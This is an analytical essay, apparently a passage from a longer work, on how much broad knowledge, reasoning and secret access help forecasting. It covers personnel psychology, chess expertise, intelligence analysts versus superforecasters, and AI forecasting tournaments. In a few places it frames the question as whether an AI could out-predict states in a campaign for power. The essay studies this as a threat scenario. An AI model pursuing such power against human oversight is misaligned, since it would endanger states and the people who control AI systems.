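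Ability also seems to affect job performance directly, but less than it does indirectly, through job knowledge. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) reports that the direct effect is about 20% as large as the indirect effect in jobs without supervisory duties, so about five sixths of the benefit of ability in those jobs comes through job knowledge. For supervisors, the direct effect is about half as large as the indirect one, so two thirds of the benefit comes through job knowledge. Perhaps supervisors more often face problems that their training didn't cover. If so, reasoning would matter even more to somebody planning a campaign against a state.

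Path analysis can't show that the researcher assumed the right direction of influence. For example, good workers might learn more because their managers give them more varied work. Taking the measurements in sequence helps, as Ree, Carretta and Teachout (1995) did in *A Path Model of U.S. Air Force Pilot Training and Its Antecedents*. They studied 3,428 officers who completed a 53-week course. Before the course, the officers took tests of general ability and aviation knowledge. During it, they sat written exams and flew test flights graded by pilots who hadn't taught them.

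In Ree and colleagues' study of trainee pilots, general ability improved flying only through what the trainees knew. Those who arrived knowing more about aviation flew better on the early test flights, but this prior knowledge had almost no effect on how much they learned in class afterwards. The researchers suggest that they may have found no direct effect of ability because all the trainees had little flying experience. The data also exclude trainees who dropped out, usually about 22%.

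These results favour knowledge, but the knowledge is deep and limited to one subject, like Dendral's rules of chemistry. A job knowledge test for cooks covers cooking, and nothing in this research suggests that broader knowledge, such as knowledge of tax law, makes someone a better cook.

### Correcting the estimates

Employers can also test applicants and see how well the scores predict later performance. In Schmidt and Hunter's summary of 85 years of such research, general ability tests correlated 0.51 with job performance, and job knowledge tests correlated 0.48. The figure for general ability included a correction for range restriction, the narrowing of scores that occurs when a study covers only people who passed some selection. If a bakery hires only the top-scoring applicants, its staff will have similar scores, so the scores won't predict well who bakes best, even if they would have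 among all applicants.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, showed that researchers had made the correction for range restriction far too large. For general ability, the average correlation in the original studies was 0.28. Allowing for the unreliability of supervisors' ratings raised it to 0.36, which seems reasonable, and correcting for range restriction then raised it to 0.51. But those studies didn't use the test to decide whom to hire. Most of them tested current employees, so selection had probably narrowed the range of scores very little.

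After dropping this correction and adding other datasets, Sackett and colleagues put the figure for general ability at 0.31. They accept that some range restriction probably remains, so this may be slightly too low. Their follow-up article, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), gives 0.40 for job knowledge and an updated estimate of 0.23 for general ability. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences in performance that a test accounts for. Job knowledge therefore accounts for 16%, and general ability for about 10% if the 0.31 estimate is used.

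Their criticism is also a reason to be careful with Hunter's path analysis. He reported a correlation of 0.80 between ability and job knowledge, while Schmidt and Hunter's summary uses 0.48, which is not corrected for measurement error. Ability may still work largely through knowledge, but the strength of each step is uncertain.

Learning a job also has diminishing returns. In the mid-level jobs that Schmidt and Hunter discuss, performance rises steadily with experience for about five years and then levels off, apparently because people have learned most of what the job requires. The benefit of ability lasts longer. Hambrick and colleagues cite data on about 16,000 American workers in which ability still correlated at 0.20 with supervisors' ratings among people with more than ten years in the job.

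### Memory and skill in games

In 1973, the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon published an experiment on what chess players remember. They showed a master, a good club player and a beginner a position from the middle of a real game for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild it from memory. The master put about 16 pieces in the right place, the club player about 8 and the beginner about 4. When Chase and Simon placed the pieces at random, the master did no better than the others.

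The master had learned to recognise common groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and could remember each group as one item. He didn't have a better memory in general. His knowledge substituted for raw ability, but this benefit can disappear quickly when a situation stops resembling what a person has studied. Later experiments with more players found that masters do have a small advantage on random boards, perhaps because even a random board contains a few familiar groups.

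Remembering a chess position isn't the same as playing well. In a 2016 meta-analysis of 19 studies, Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.22 between mental ability and chess skill. By comparison, Hambrick and colleagues mention a study in which a chess-specific measure correlated at 0.68 with players' ratings.

Burgoyne's team also found that fluid ability correlated with skill at 0.33 among unranked players but only 0.10 among ranked ones. This difference may not mean that reasoning matters less as players learn more, because nearly all the ranked players were adults and nearly all the unranked ones were young, and the studies measured their skill in different ways. Range restriction could also explain part of the difference, because players who reason poorly may give up before they earn a ranking.

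In a study of 263 players of the board game Go, fluid ability predicted good moves about as well among experts as among beginners. Tests of general abilities had an average correlation of 0.18 with the ability to choose good moves, and tests of the same abilities using Go positions had a correlation of 0.46. Chess and Go programs allow a cleaner comparison of knowledge and calculation, because their designers can change a program's knowledge without changing how far ahead it calculates.

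### Whether knowledge makes up for ability

Some psychologists have proposed that people with enough knowledge can get round the limits of their ability. An experienced driver, for example, no longer has to think about the gears, so a poor memory for instructions stops mattering. To test this hypothesis, researchers can measure people's knowledge *K* and ability *R*, and fit a formula such as

performance = *a* × *K* + *b* × *R* + *c* × *K* × *R*

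If knowledge reduces the need for ability, *c* is negative, because each extra unit of ability helps people less the more they know. If *c* is positive, knowledge and ability increase each other's effect on performance. If *c* is zero, their effects add together.

In 2002, David Hambrick and Randall Engle had adults listen to made-up radio broadcasts of baseball games and then answer questions about what had happened. People who knew a lot about baseball remembered much more, but so did people with greater working memory capacity, which is how much information a person can keep in mind while doing something else. Greater capacity helped knowledgeable listeners at least as much as those who knew little about baseball. Hahn and Kellogg (2018) count the result as evidence that people with good working memories get more out of what they know.

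Elizabeth Meinz and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2012 when they tested 155 students on skills used in Texas Hold 'em poker, such as judging the strength of a hand. On average, poker knowledge accounted for about 36% of the differences in skill, and working memory for another 7%. They found no sign that working memory mattered less to students who knew more. The study didn't measure the students' winnings, and people who know a lot about poker will naturally do well on a test of judging hands, so the results may exaggerate how much knowledge matters in a real game.

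Hambrick and colleagues also describe a study of pianists sight-reading music, in which practice accounted for 45% of the differences in performance and working memory for another 7.4%, again with no sign that one reduced the effect of the other. A study of how well 86 pilots recalled and understood air traffic control instructions found the same.

There are exceptions. In one study, 67 people with varying knowledge of geology mapped the bedrock of an area from the rocks visible on the surface. The ability to picture shapes in space improved the maps, but only among people who knew less geology. Presumably the others recognised the kind of structure and didn't have to picture it from scratch. In another study, working memory predicted pilots' awareness of their situation only among those who were poor at drawing on their aviation knowledge.

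The evidence suggests that the effects of knowledge and ability on performance are mostly additive. It isn't conclusive, because a study of about a hundred people could easily miss a modest positive or negative *c*. Much of the research, including the baseball and poker studies, also involved the same researcher, Hambrick, though he led the geology study, which found otherwise.

If the effects of knowledge and ability add up, a large enough advantage in knowledge can compensate for weaker reasoning, though reasoning still matters. The poker results give a rough idea of how much knowledge this takes. Assuming that poker knowledge and working memory are unrelated, a student one standard deviation below average in working memory could make up for it by being less than half a standard deviation above average in knowledge. (The standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from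 the average.) But knowledge can compensate only up to a point, because there is only so much to know about judging a poker hand.

### Experts who know more but predict no better

Expert knowledge sometimes hardly helps. In 1991, Colin Camerer and Eric Johnson reviewed research on experts who make predictions, such as clinicians judging patients and committees choosing students. The experts knew far more than novices, but their predictions were often little better, and simple statistical formulas usually beat both.

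Experts apply their knowledge inconsistently. Researchers can use an expert's past judgments to work out how much weight the expert usually gives each piece of information, then turn those weights into a formula. The formula often predicts better than the expert because it always gives the same answer for the same information. The expert evidently knew which information mattered but didn't always apply that knowledge well.

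Experts also see exceptions too often. Suppose a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, as he does every week, but an expert knows that he has just broken his leg. The expert is right to overrule the formula. But experts learn to look for such details, and they tend to overrule the formula even when the details mean little. Broad knowledge could make this worse, since someone who knows more can think of more reasons why a case is special.

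More experience fixes these mistakes only if people find out when they are wrong. A weather forecaster who says rain is likely tomorrow knows by the next evening whether it rained, and gets hundreds of these lessons a year. A manager who hires staff may wait years to see how good a new employee is, and she never sees how the applicants she rejected would have done. If she also gives the best training to the people she expects to succeed, their success will seem to confirm her judgment even if that judgment was worthless.

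Feedback is useful when it is quick and clear, covers the options a person turned down, and isn't affected by the person's prediction. There must also be a stable pattern to learn. Chess meets these conditions fairly well, but a struggle for power between states meets hardly any of them. Wars are rare and have many causes, nobody sees what a different policy would have led to, and opponents change their methods. An AI that had read every military history would know much more about past wars than any general, but it couldn't learn from those books how untried policies would have turned out. Still, some people forecast political events much better than others, so some useful learning is possible.

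### How far the results apply to AI

All of this research compares people with other people, so the range of knowledge it covers is, in effect, severely restricted. Even the best-read person has read only a tiny part of what a language model trains on. If small differences in knowledge account for 16% of the variation in job performance, much larger differences might account for far more.

Statisticians can correct for range restriction when they know how widely scores vary among all applicants and can assume the relationship stays the same outside the observed range. Neither condition holds for AI. Nobody has a sensible measure of how much more a model knows than a person, and the levelling off after five years in a job suggests the relationship changes even within the human range. The poker formula, for example, would predict absurdly good play from a player a hundred standard deviations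 above average in knowledge.

In people, broad knowledge is a sign of good reasoning, because people have to understand much of what they read to remember it. An employer can reasonably infer that an applicant who knows a great deal learns quickly. The same inference about an AI would be risky, because training might give it vast knowledge without comparable skill in using it.

Finally, no person has ever come close to knowing every field, so these studies can't show what that breadth would add. *n* fields can be paired in *n*(*n* − 1)/2 ways, so somebody who has mastered three fields can connect three pairs, while an AI that knew a thousand could connect 499,500. Most of those pairs are surely useless, and a large organisation can already put experts from different fields in the same room. But if a few combinations were very valuable and nobody had thought to bring the right experts together,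 breadth could be worth much more to an AI than it has ever been to a person.

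## Human forecasters with and without secret access

Between 1987 and 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts to put probabilities on future political and economic events. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that specialists predicted events in their own subject hardly any better than informed non-specialists did. Kokotajlo's *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019) reports that many of the experts did worse than random guessing, and that all of them did worse than simple rules, such as assuming that a trend would continue.

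Tetlock called the informed outsiders "dilettantes", which has misled some readers. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review for the research consultancy Arb, points out that the dilettantes also had doctorates and were just working outside their own field. Undergraduates did far worse. Forecasters therefore seem to need a lot of general knowledge, but specialising further in a country or subject adds little.

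How the experts thought mattered more than their specialism. Tetlock divided them into hedgehogs, who "know one big thing" and apply it everywhere, and foxes, who combine many small ideas and distrust grand schemes. Foxes forecast better. They draw on broad knowledge, which an AI that has read everything would also have, but they also doubt their own conclusions and weigh conflicting explanations against each other, which is part of reasoning. Wide reading doesn't guarantee these habits, since someone could read every theory of international relations and still apply only their favourite.

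### How a tournament works

In 2011, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, began a four-year forecasting tournament. Five research teams and a control group answered hundreds of questions, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. Other questions were about oil prices and changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe (*Forecasting tournaments*, 2014). Most questions were about events between a month and a year away. Forecasters gave probabilities and could update them as news came in. AI systems now enter similar tournaments.

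IARPA used the Brier score, which is the mean squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives the South China Sea incident an 80% chance. If it happens, the gap is 0.2 and her score is 0.2² = 0.04. If it doesn't, the gap is 0.8 and her score is 0.64. If she gives ten events an 80% chance and eight of them happen, she averages

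(8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so forecasters do best on average by giving the probability they believe.

The tournament used an older version of the score that also counts the error in the probability given to the event not happening. This doubles the score for a yes-or-no question, so 0.16 becomes 0.32, which was about the middle of the field. In the second year, the best superforecaster scored 0.14.

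The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers. It recruited thousands of volunteers online and combined their forecasts. Each year it gave the most accurate 2% or so the title of superforecaster and put them in teams together the following year. Roughly 70% of them kept their status from one year to the next, so luck can't explain most of their success.

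### The claim of a 30% advantage

In November 2013, the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst who could read intercepted messages and other secret data. The claim spread widely. Karvetski (2021) repeated a figure of over 30% in *Superforecasters*, a white paper from the company Good Judgment.

The study usually cited is an unpublished one by Seth Goldstein, who managed the programme at IARPA, and his colleagues. It compared the Good Judgment Project's best method of combining forecasts with the intelligence community's internal prediction market on 139 questions in 2013 and 2014. The project scored about 0.15 and the market about 0.23 (lower is better), which made the project 34.7% more accurate.

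That percentage is the reduction in the Brier score, not how much more often the project was right. If the scores are on the tournament's doubled scale, as seems likely, a forecaster who was always 92% confident and right 92% of the time would score about 0.15, while one who did the same at 87% would score about 0.23.

In a prediction market, people trade claims that pay out if an event happens. If a claim that would pay $1 trades at 60 cents, the traders collectively think the event has about a 60% chance. The intelligence community's market ran on a classified network and used points instead of money. It received an estimated 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people over its lifetime (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022, *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*), but only several hundred took part regularly (Stastny and Lehner, 2018, *Comparative evaluation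 of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*). When few people trade on a question, a wrong price can go uncorrected.

The Good Judgment Project got much more out of its volunteers' answers by giving extra weight to people with better records, then pushing the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%. To see why the push helps, suppose three people start at even odds, and each has an independent piece of evidence that justifies 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Together, their evidence justifies odds of (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is 93%, but averaging their answers would give only 70%. Real forecasters share much of their evidence, so the right push is smaller, and the project tuned how far to push.

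The two groups in Goldstein's comparison therefore differed in how their forecasts were combined as well as in their access to secrets. The project's forecasts also came from both ordinary volunteers and superforecasters, so the study didn't measure how superforecasters alone would have done. In 2017, the project's researchers mistakenly described the study as a comparison between superforecasters and analysts. The Arb review made a similar mistake until a reader objected.

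A fairer test compares the analysts' market with the project's own market for the public. According to technicalities and colleagues, the two did about equally well. IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), a follow-up by Arb's founders, reports that the public forecasters had a 10% advantage in a fair comparison, but that it wasn't statistically significant. A simple average of the public forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market, which suggests that much of the project's lead came from how it combined forecasts.

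In Good Judgment's reply, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler accept that nobody has data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. They also note that fewer than 20% of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared, so his figure can't have come from the finished study. They still argue indirectly for superforecasters, pointing out that in the tournament's fourth year, a market made up only of superforecasters did about as well as the combining method that had beaten the analysts the year before.

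This makes it plausible that superforecasters would have beaten the analysts' market. But this inference combines results from different years and different questions, and there may still be a difference too small to detect. The analysts also weren't selected for accuracy as superforecasters were, so even a win for superforecasters wouldn't show how much the secrets helped the analysts.

The near-tie between the two markets has at least two explanations. Secrets may have added little on these questions, or they may have helped a lot while the analysts' other disadvantages cancelled the benefit. For example, the project gave its volunteers gift cards for a year's work, while analysts made their forecasts alongside demanding jobs. Many analysts are also specialists, and nobody outside the agencies knows how often they bet on questions outside their fields.

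The agencies made little use of the forecasts. One official told Samotin and colleagues that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had cited the market before its funding ran out in 2020. Of the 25 officials they interviewed, 60% named bureaucratic politics as an obstacle and 56% named a lack of interest in probability estimates. Agencies could ignore an AI's forecasts for the same reasons, even if the forecasts were excellent.

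### Forecasts before and after reading restricted reports

Stastny and Lehner came closer to measuring how much access to restricted files adds to forecasting accuracy. They drew 99 questions from 41 sensitive intelligence reports and recruited five experienced analysts, who gave probabilities before and after reading each report. The second forecast was more accurate in 113 cases and less accurate in 91, a difference that could be due to chance.

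The average scores make the reports look better. In *Too soon to tell ...*, a commentary on the study, Mandel (2019) calculated from the same data that the readers' Brier score improved from 0.194 on their first forecasts to 0.150 on their second. The classified market scored 0.188 on the same questions. But Mandel's figures for the second forecasts look wrong. The scores vary so widely around the average that nearly all of those forecasts would have to be close to 0% or 100%, and the readers' first forecasts were far less extreme.

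Neither result isolates the effect of secrecy, because the readers already had clearances and may have known some of the secrets beforehand, and because the reports contained expert analysis as well as facts. In 37 cases, readers moved their forecast away from the report's conclusion, and 32 of those changes improved the forecast. Stastny and Lehner infer that readers learned something useful from the reports' explanations even when the predictions were poor.

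They found that the classified market was more accurate than the reports, with an average error of 0.302 against 0.416. However, the reports mostly used phrases such as "moderate confidence", so the five readers had to guess which probabilities the authors meant. Mandel found that readers who were better forecasters themselves also made more accurate guesses, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five. The study may therefore have measured the readers' skill more than the reports' accuracy.

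### The Canadian record

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, measured the calibration and discrimination of more than 1,500 forecasts that a Canadian intelligence unit made over about six years. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 75% of the events she calls 75% likely happen. She discriminates well if she gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Someone who knows that 30% of the events on a list will happen can be perfectly calibrated by saying 30% every time, but he won't discriminate at all.

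The Canadian analysts did very well on both measures. Their main fault was underconfidence, and forecasts closer to 0% or 100% would have been more accurate. In *Policy Options*, Mandel and Barnes add that senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones, which suggests experience helped. A follow-up study of 3,622 forecasts, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found no evidence that the analysts had scored well mainly because the topics were easy.

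This record is evidence against the idea that professional analysts are poor forecasters. But it doesn't show that they did well because of secrets, since no public forecasters answered the same questions. People can be well calibrated without secrets. Moore, Swift and colleagues found in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* that the tournament's public forecasters were overconfident by only about 3%. Stastny and Lehner also cite a calibration index on which 0 is perfect. The Canadian forecasts scored 0.016, a set of unclassified reports 0.018, and the sensitive American reports 0.097. The questions differed, so these figures don't rank the forecasters, but they give no sign that secret access improves calibration.

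### Trusting secrets too much

People tend to give information more weight because it is secret. Travers and colleagues named this tendency the secrecy heuristic. In one of their experiments, people judged a government document to be higher quality when told it was secret than when told it was public. Goldstein and colleagues listed the heuristic as one possible reason for the analysts' worse score.

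Overestimating a secret source's reliability could greatly distort a forecast. Suppose public evidence puts the chance of a coup at 30%, or odds of 3 to 7, and an informant then says that a coup will happen. If he is right 60% of the time whether or not a coup is coming, his report multiplies the odds by 60/40, or 1.5, which raises the chance to 39%. An analyst who thinks the informant is right 90% of the time will multiply the odds by 9 instead and arrive at 79%.

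| What the analyst does with the report | Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 30% | 0.25 |
| Gives it the right weight | 39% | 0.24 |
| Trusts it too much | 79% | 0.40 |

The secret helps very little here, even when used perfectly, and trusting it too much is far worse than never having seen it. The rule that a lone decision maker can't lose by receiving information assumes that she knows how reliable the information is. It isn't clear how often trained analysts trust secrets too much, since judging sources is part of their job.

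### What accurate forecasters have in common

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers et al., 2015) studied 743 of the project's volunteers, who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. The more accurate forecasters tended to score higher on tests of intelligence and political knowledge, and to be more open-minded. They also spent longer thinking about each question and updated their forecasts more often.

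A statistical model combining these traits and habits with training and teamwork had a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy, so it accounted for about 41% of the differences in accuracy between people. The volunteers were well above average in intelligence and political knowledge, and this narrow range may hide some of the benefit of both, as in research on job performance.

Most of these results are correlations, and causation could run the other way. For example, people who find they are good at forecasting might enjoy it more and spend longer on it. The evidence on training is stronger because the project randomly chose who received it. A lesson that took about an hour to read improved accuracy in all four years. It covered probability, common biases and comparison classes (checking how often similar events have happened before). The lesson gave people better methods rather than more facts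 about Russia or Zimbabwe.

Tetlock has also written that commitment to belief updating and self-improvement predicts who becomes a superforecaster about three times as strongly as intelligence does. Kokotajlo looked for the data behind this claim but found none. A later paper, quoted in the discussion of Arb's review, found that asking forecasters about their expertise or thinking style did not help identify the consistently accurate ones. Their updating habits and scores on fluid intelligence tests were more promising.

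Superforecasters had access to the same public information as other volunteers. Across the tournament, they were more accurate about events 300 days away than regular forecasters were about events 100 days away. This is good evidence that people can forecast much better by making better use of public information. But superforecasters knew more about politics, reasoned better and worked harder than other volunteers, so their advantage doesn't show what broad knowledge could achieve alone.

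### When secrets should help most

No study described here randomly assigned access to secrets. Agencies can't legally hand classified files to a random sample of volunteers, and they would be reluctant to withhold files from analysts working on a real threat. Many in the intelligence community also resist scientific scoring of their accuracy and prefer to have reviewers critique the analysis, according to MITRE's *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*.

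An agency could still run a fair trial by recruiting newly cleared analysts, giving them all the same questions, and randomly choosing which of them see the classified file on each one. Every analyst would answer some questions with secrets and some without, so differences in skill would largely cancel out. They would have to work separately, because a team discussion or a market price could reveal the secrets to analysts who weren't supposed to have them.

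In such a trial, the benefit of secret access would probably depend heavily on the question. Secrets should help most when a few people have already decided what will happen and are hiding it. If an intercepted order justifies raising the chance of an attack from 50% to 95%, the expected Brier score falls from 0.25 to about 0.05. But no agency knows next year's oil price, because it depends on decisions that millions of people haven't made yet.

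The Russian invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 fits this pattern. American intelligence agencies called the risk of invasion notable in early December 2021 and later called it very high. According to IFP, users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, didn't put the chance above 50% until mid-February. They could read the official warnings but not most of the secret evidence behind them, and many were evidently unconvinced. Knowledge of Russia's plans was less useful for predicting how the war would go. American officials warned that Kyiv might fall within days, but it did not fall.

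We can't tell from one famous case how often secrets give analysts such a lead, and tournaments may leave out many of the questions where they would. IARPA's questions generally concerned events more than a month away, and by then many military secrets are out of date. Organisers also need to be able to learn the answer, usually from news reports. A question about where an enemy submarine is tonight would fail both tests, but an agency with good secret sources should beat even the best-read forecaster on questions like that.

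## AI systems in forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments are a good test of what an AI can do with public knowledge. Nearly all entrants can read the same news, statistics and market prices, and none can have memorised the answers, because the events haven't happened yet. An AI that wins must have used the public record better than its rivals or had information they lacked.

Only live tournaments, which cover events that haven't happened yet, rule out the possibility that an AI system already knows the outcome. Researchers often test their systems on past events instead, because they can score the forecasts immediately. But the model may have read about the outcome in training, or its search engine may return an article published after the event. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on one forecasting system, describes this problem as surprisingly hard to prevent.

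Most AI forecasters are ordinary language models with extra software called a scaffold. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a scaffold as a program that leads a model such as ChatGPT or Claude through a long research process. The start-up Cassi AI's system, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news on each, and discards outdated or irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and chooses a final probability.

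### Level with superforecasters on ForecastBench

ForecastBench is an ongoing forecasting tournament. Half its questions are "dataset questions", which software generates from records such as share prices and conflict data. The other half are "market questions" from sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket, where people forecast the same events. In July 2026, the organisers announced in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

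The institute's test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the observed one if the AI and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The figure is 41% for Cassi's system, which was in the lead, 16% and 15% for two systems from xAI, and 14% for one from Google DeepMind. None of these figures is low enough to show a difference, but the test can miss a real difference, especially when there are few human forecasts to compare with.

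ForecastBench has very few superforecaster forecasts to compare with those of AI systems. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the scores, notes that 39 superforecasters made a single round of forecasts in July 2024, and that only 57 of their market questions have resolved. The AI systems answered later questions, so ForecastBench adjusts for differences in difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market price's Brier score (lower is better) from the forecaster's. The superforecasters scored 0.083 when the market scored 0.100, so they beat it by about 0.017. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.022 on its own questions.

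The comparison assumes that markets are equally hard to beat in every tournament. If markets have become more accurate since 2024, perhaps because AI systems now trade on them, then beating them by 0.02 is harder than it was, and the comparison understates the AI's forecasting ability.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that the comparison is unfair to the humans. The superforecasters worked mostly alone and barely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are a large part of what makes them good. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, so it has an interest in the answer, but its criticism of the design seems right to me because a single round of forecasts by people working alone will understate what a team can do. Good Judgment also objects that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really questions about data series.

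The institute itself says that its extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable with time, that the ranking may shift as more questions resolve, and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. It also suspects that dataset questions favour AI because they reward looking up a lot of data and working out how often something has happened before. In its preliminary table, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on those questions by July.

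### Copying the market

ForecastBench gives entrants a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, so an entrant could do quite well by submitting that price as its forecast. Good Judgment points out that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had been given.

Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. Dominus describes the benchmark as the market price that entrants saw, but the scoring rule uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, which nobody had seen and is slightly more accurate. Even so, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better than they would have by copying the price they saw.

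ForecastBench also runs its own basic models, which can't look up news, with and without the market price. On an index where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100, they typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. So these models' broad knowledge alone made their forecasts barely better than always saying 50%, and when they were given the crowd's forecast, they made it slightly worse.

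*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reproduces a leaderboard from April 2026, which suggests that a good scaffold didn't add much. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, given the crowd's forecast but no search, scored 67.8. Cassi's system, which uses search and several models, scored 67.9, and the superforecasters scored 70.9. Cassi has improved its system since then.

The superforecasters could see the price too, and one of them wrote that the market's 36% was about right. Copying the price therefore doesn't give the AI an unfair advantage, but it makes matching the superforecasters' scores less impressive, since two entrants who stay close to the same price will get similar scores.

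Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. The system's written explanations showed that it relied heavily on trackers of market prices. In September 2025, by contrast, superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100% while the market stayed in the low 90s, and the cut happened. But one confident, correct forecast isn't much evidence, and a company choosing its own examples will naturally choose good ones.

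Some AI forecasts contain information that market prices don't. *AIA Forecaster* reports that on 1,610 questions from a busy prediction market, its system had a Brier score of 0.126, worse than the market price's 0.111, but a combination of the two scored better than either alone.

### The Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. According to the Hindustan Times, the questions included the price of Brent crude and whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres.

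Forecasting start-ups build on the models they rent. Mantic gives its system specialised datasets from behind paywalls. Preseen tries to score news pundits on their past accuracy, so that its system can identify the reliable ones. Many combine models from different companies and have them debate. Start-ups can also give the AI a snapshot of old data, have it forecast an event that has already happened, then change its instructions and run it again, which no human forecaster can do. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* attributes the success of AI forecasters to large amounts of public and private data, which would make their wins weak evidence for the power of public knowledge alone.

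But the extras may not matter much. The winner, Jeffrey Liang of Texas, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his system. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

The humans in the Cup weren't necessarily the best in the world. Metaculus separately compares ten of its professional forecasters with the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question. That lead is far too small to distinguish from chance. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Ranked individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

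Wilson also reports that a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. Adding weaker bots made the team worse, whereas Karnofsky argued that ordinary minds might win if there were enough of them. This is a weak test of his argument because the bots didn't work together; Metaculus just combined their forecasts.

Profits have attracted even more attention than rankings. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. This was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and it was reported because it was so unusual. Traders who lose similar stakes rarely get coverage.

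### Questions that begin with "if"

An agent that wants power has to predict what will happen if it takes one action rather than another, but forecasting tournaments mostly test unconditional predictions. On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reports on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, who had tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary ones. The staff expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were probably still behind top superforecasters.

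Even a good conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Suppose a party tends to win elections when the economy is already bad. Then "if this party wins, the economy will probably be bad next year" may be true even though the party does no harm. To choose an action, a planner has to know what it would cause. The institute is testing this with Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens differently, which they can't do with real events such as wars.

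The Cup covers about four months, and forecasts over many years are harder still to check. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an edge over longer periods, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this.

Both human and AI forecasters have also underestimated progress in AI itself year after year. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the usual method of starting from how often something has happened before and adjusting a little may fail in a field changing this fast. If so, the same problem would arise in any conflict without good precedents, where having read all of history would help less. The underestimates could also be one run of bad luck, since forecasts about AI progress tend to be wrong together.

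### Thirty crowdfunding projects

In the tournaments above, the AI systems could read more than the humans. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, gave both the same few pages. The task was to predict which of 30 American technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. All the projects launched after the models' training data ended. A language model wrote a summary of about 500 words for each, leaving out its name and how much it had raised so far. The researchers registered the predictions publicly before the results were known.

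Each model compared every pair of the 30 projects twice, once in each order, for 870 comparisons per model. A project's rank depended on how many comparisons it won. The human participants were 346 managers, who made a few comparisons each, and three investors with MBA training, who each ranked all of the projects by hand on camera.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a correlation of 0.74 between its ranking and the real one. Most versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 had correlations between 0.67 and 0.71. The three investors ranged from 0.04 to 0.45, and the managers' combined ranking scored 0.19. Gemini put 79% of pairs in the right order. The draft is inconsistent about the best investor, giving both 60% and 67%, but 67% fits the correlation better.

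The gap between the best model and the best human is somewhat uncertain. Chance would produce a gap that size about 6% of the time, and the comparison is with one person out of three. The humans also had a noisier task, because each manager saw only six projects and each investor had to sort 30 at once, while a model's ranking pooled 870 of its own judgements.

The managers did much better when judged by money raised. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the true top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's picks. But two projects, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, made up 78% of the true top five's total, so this measure mostly reflects who ranked those two in their top five.

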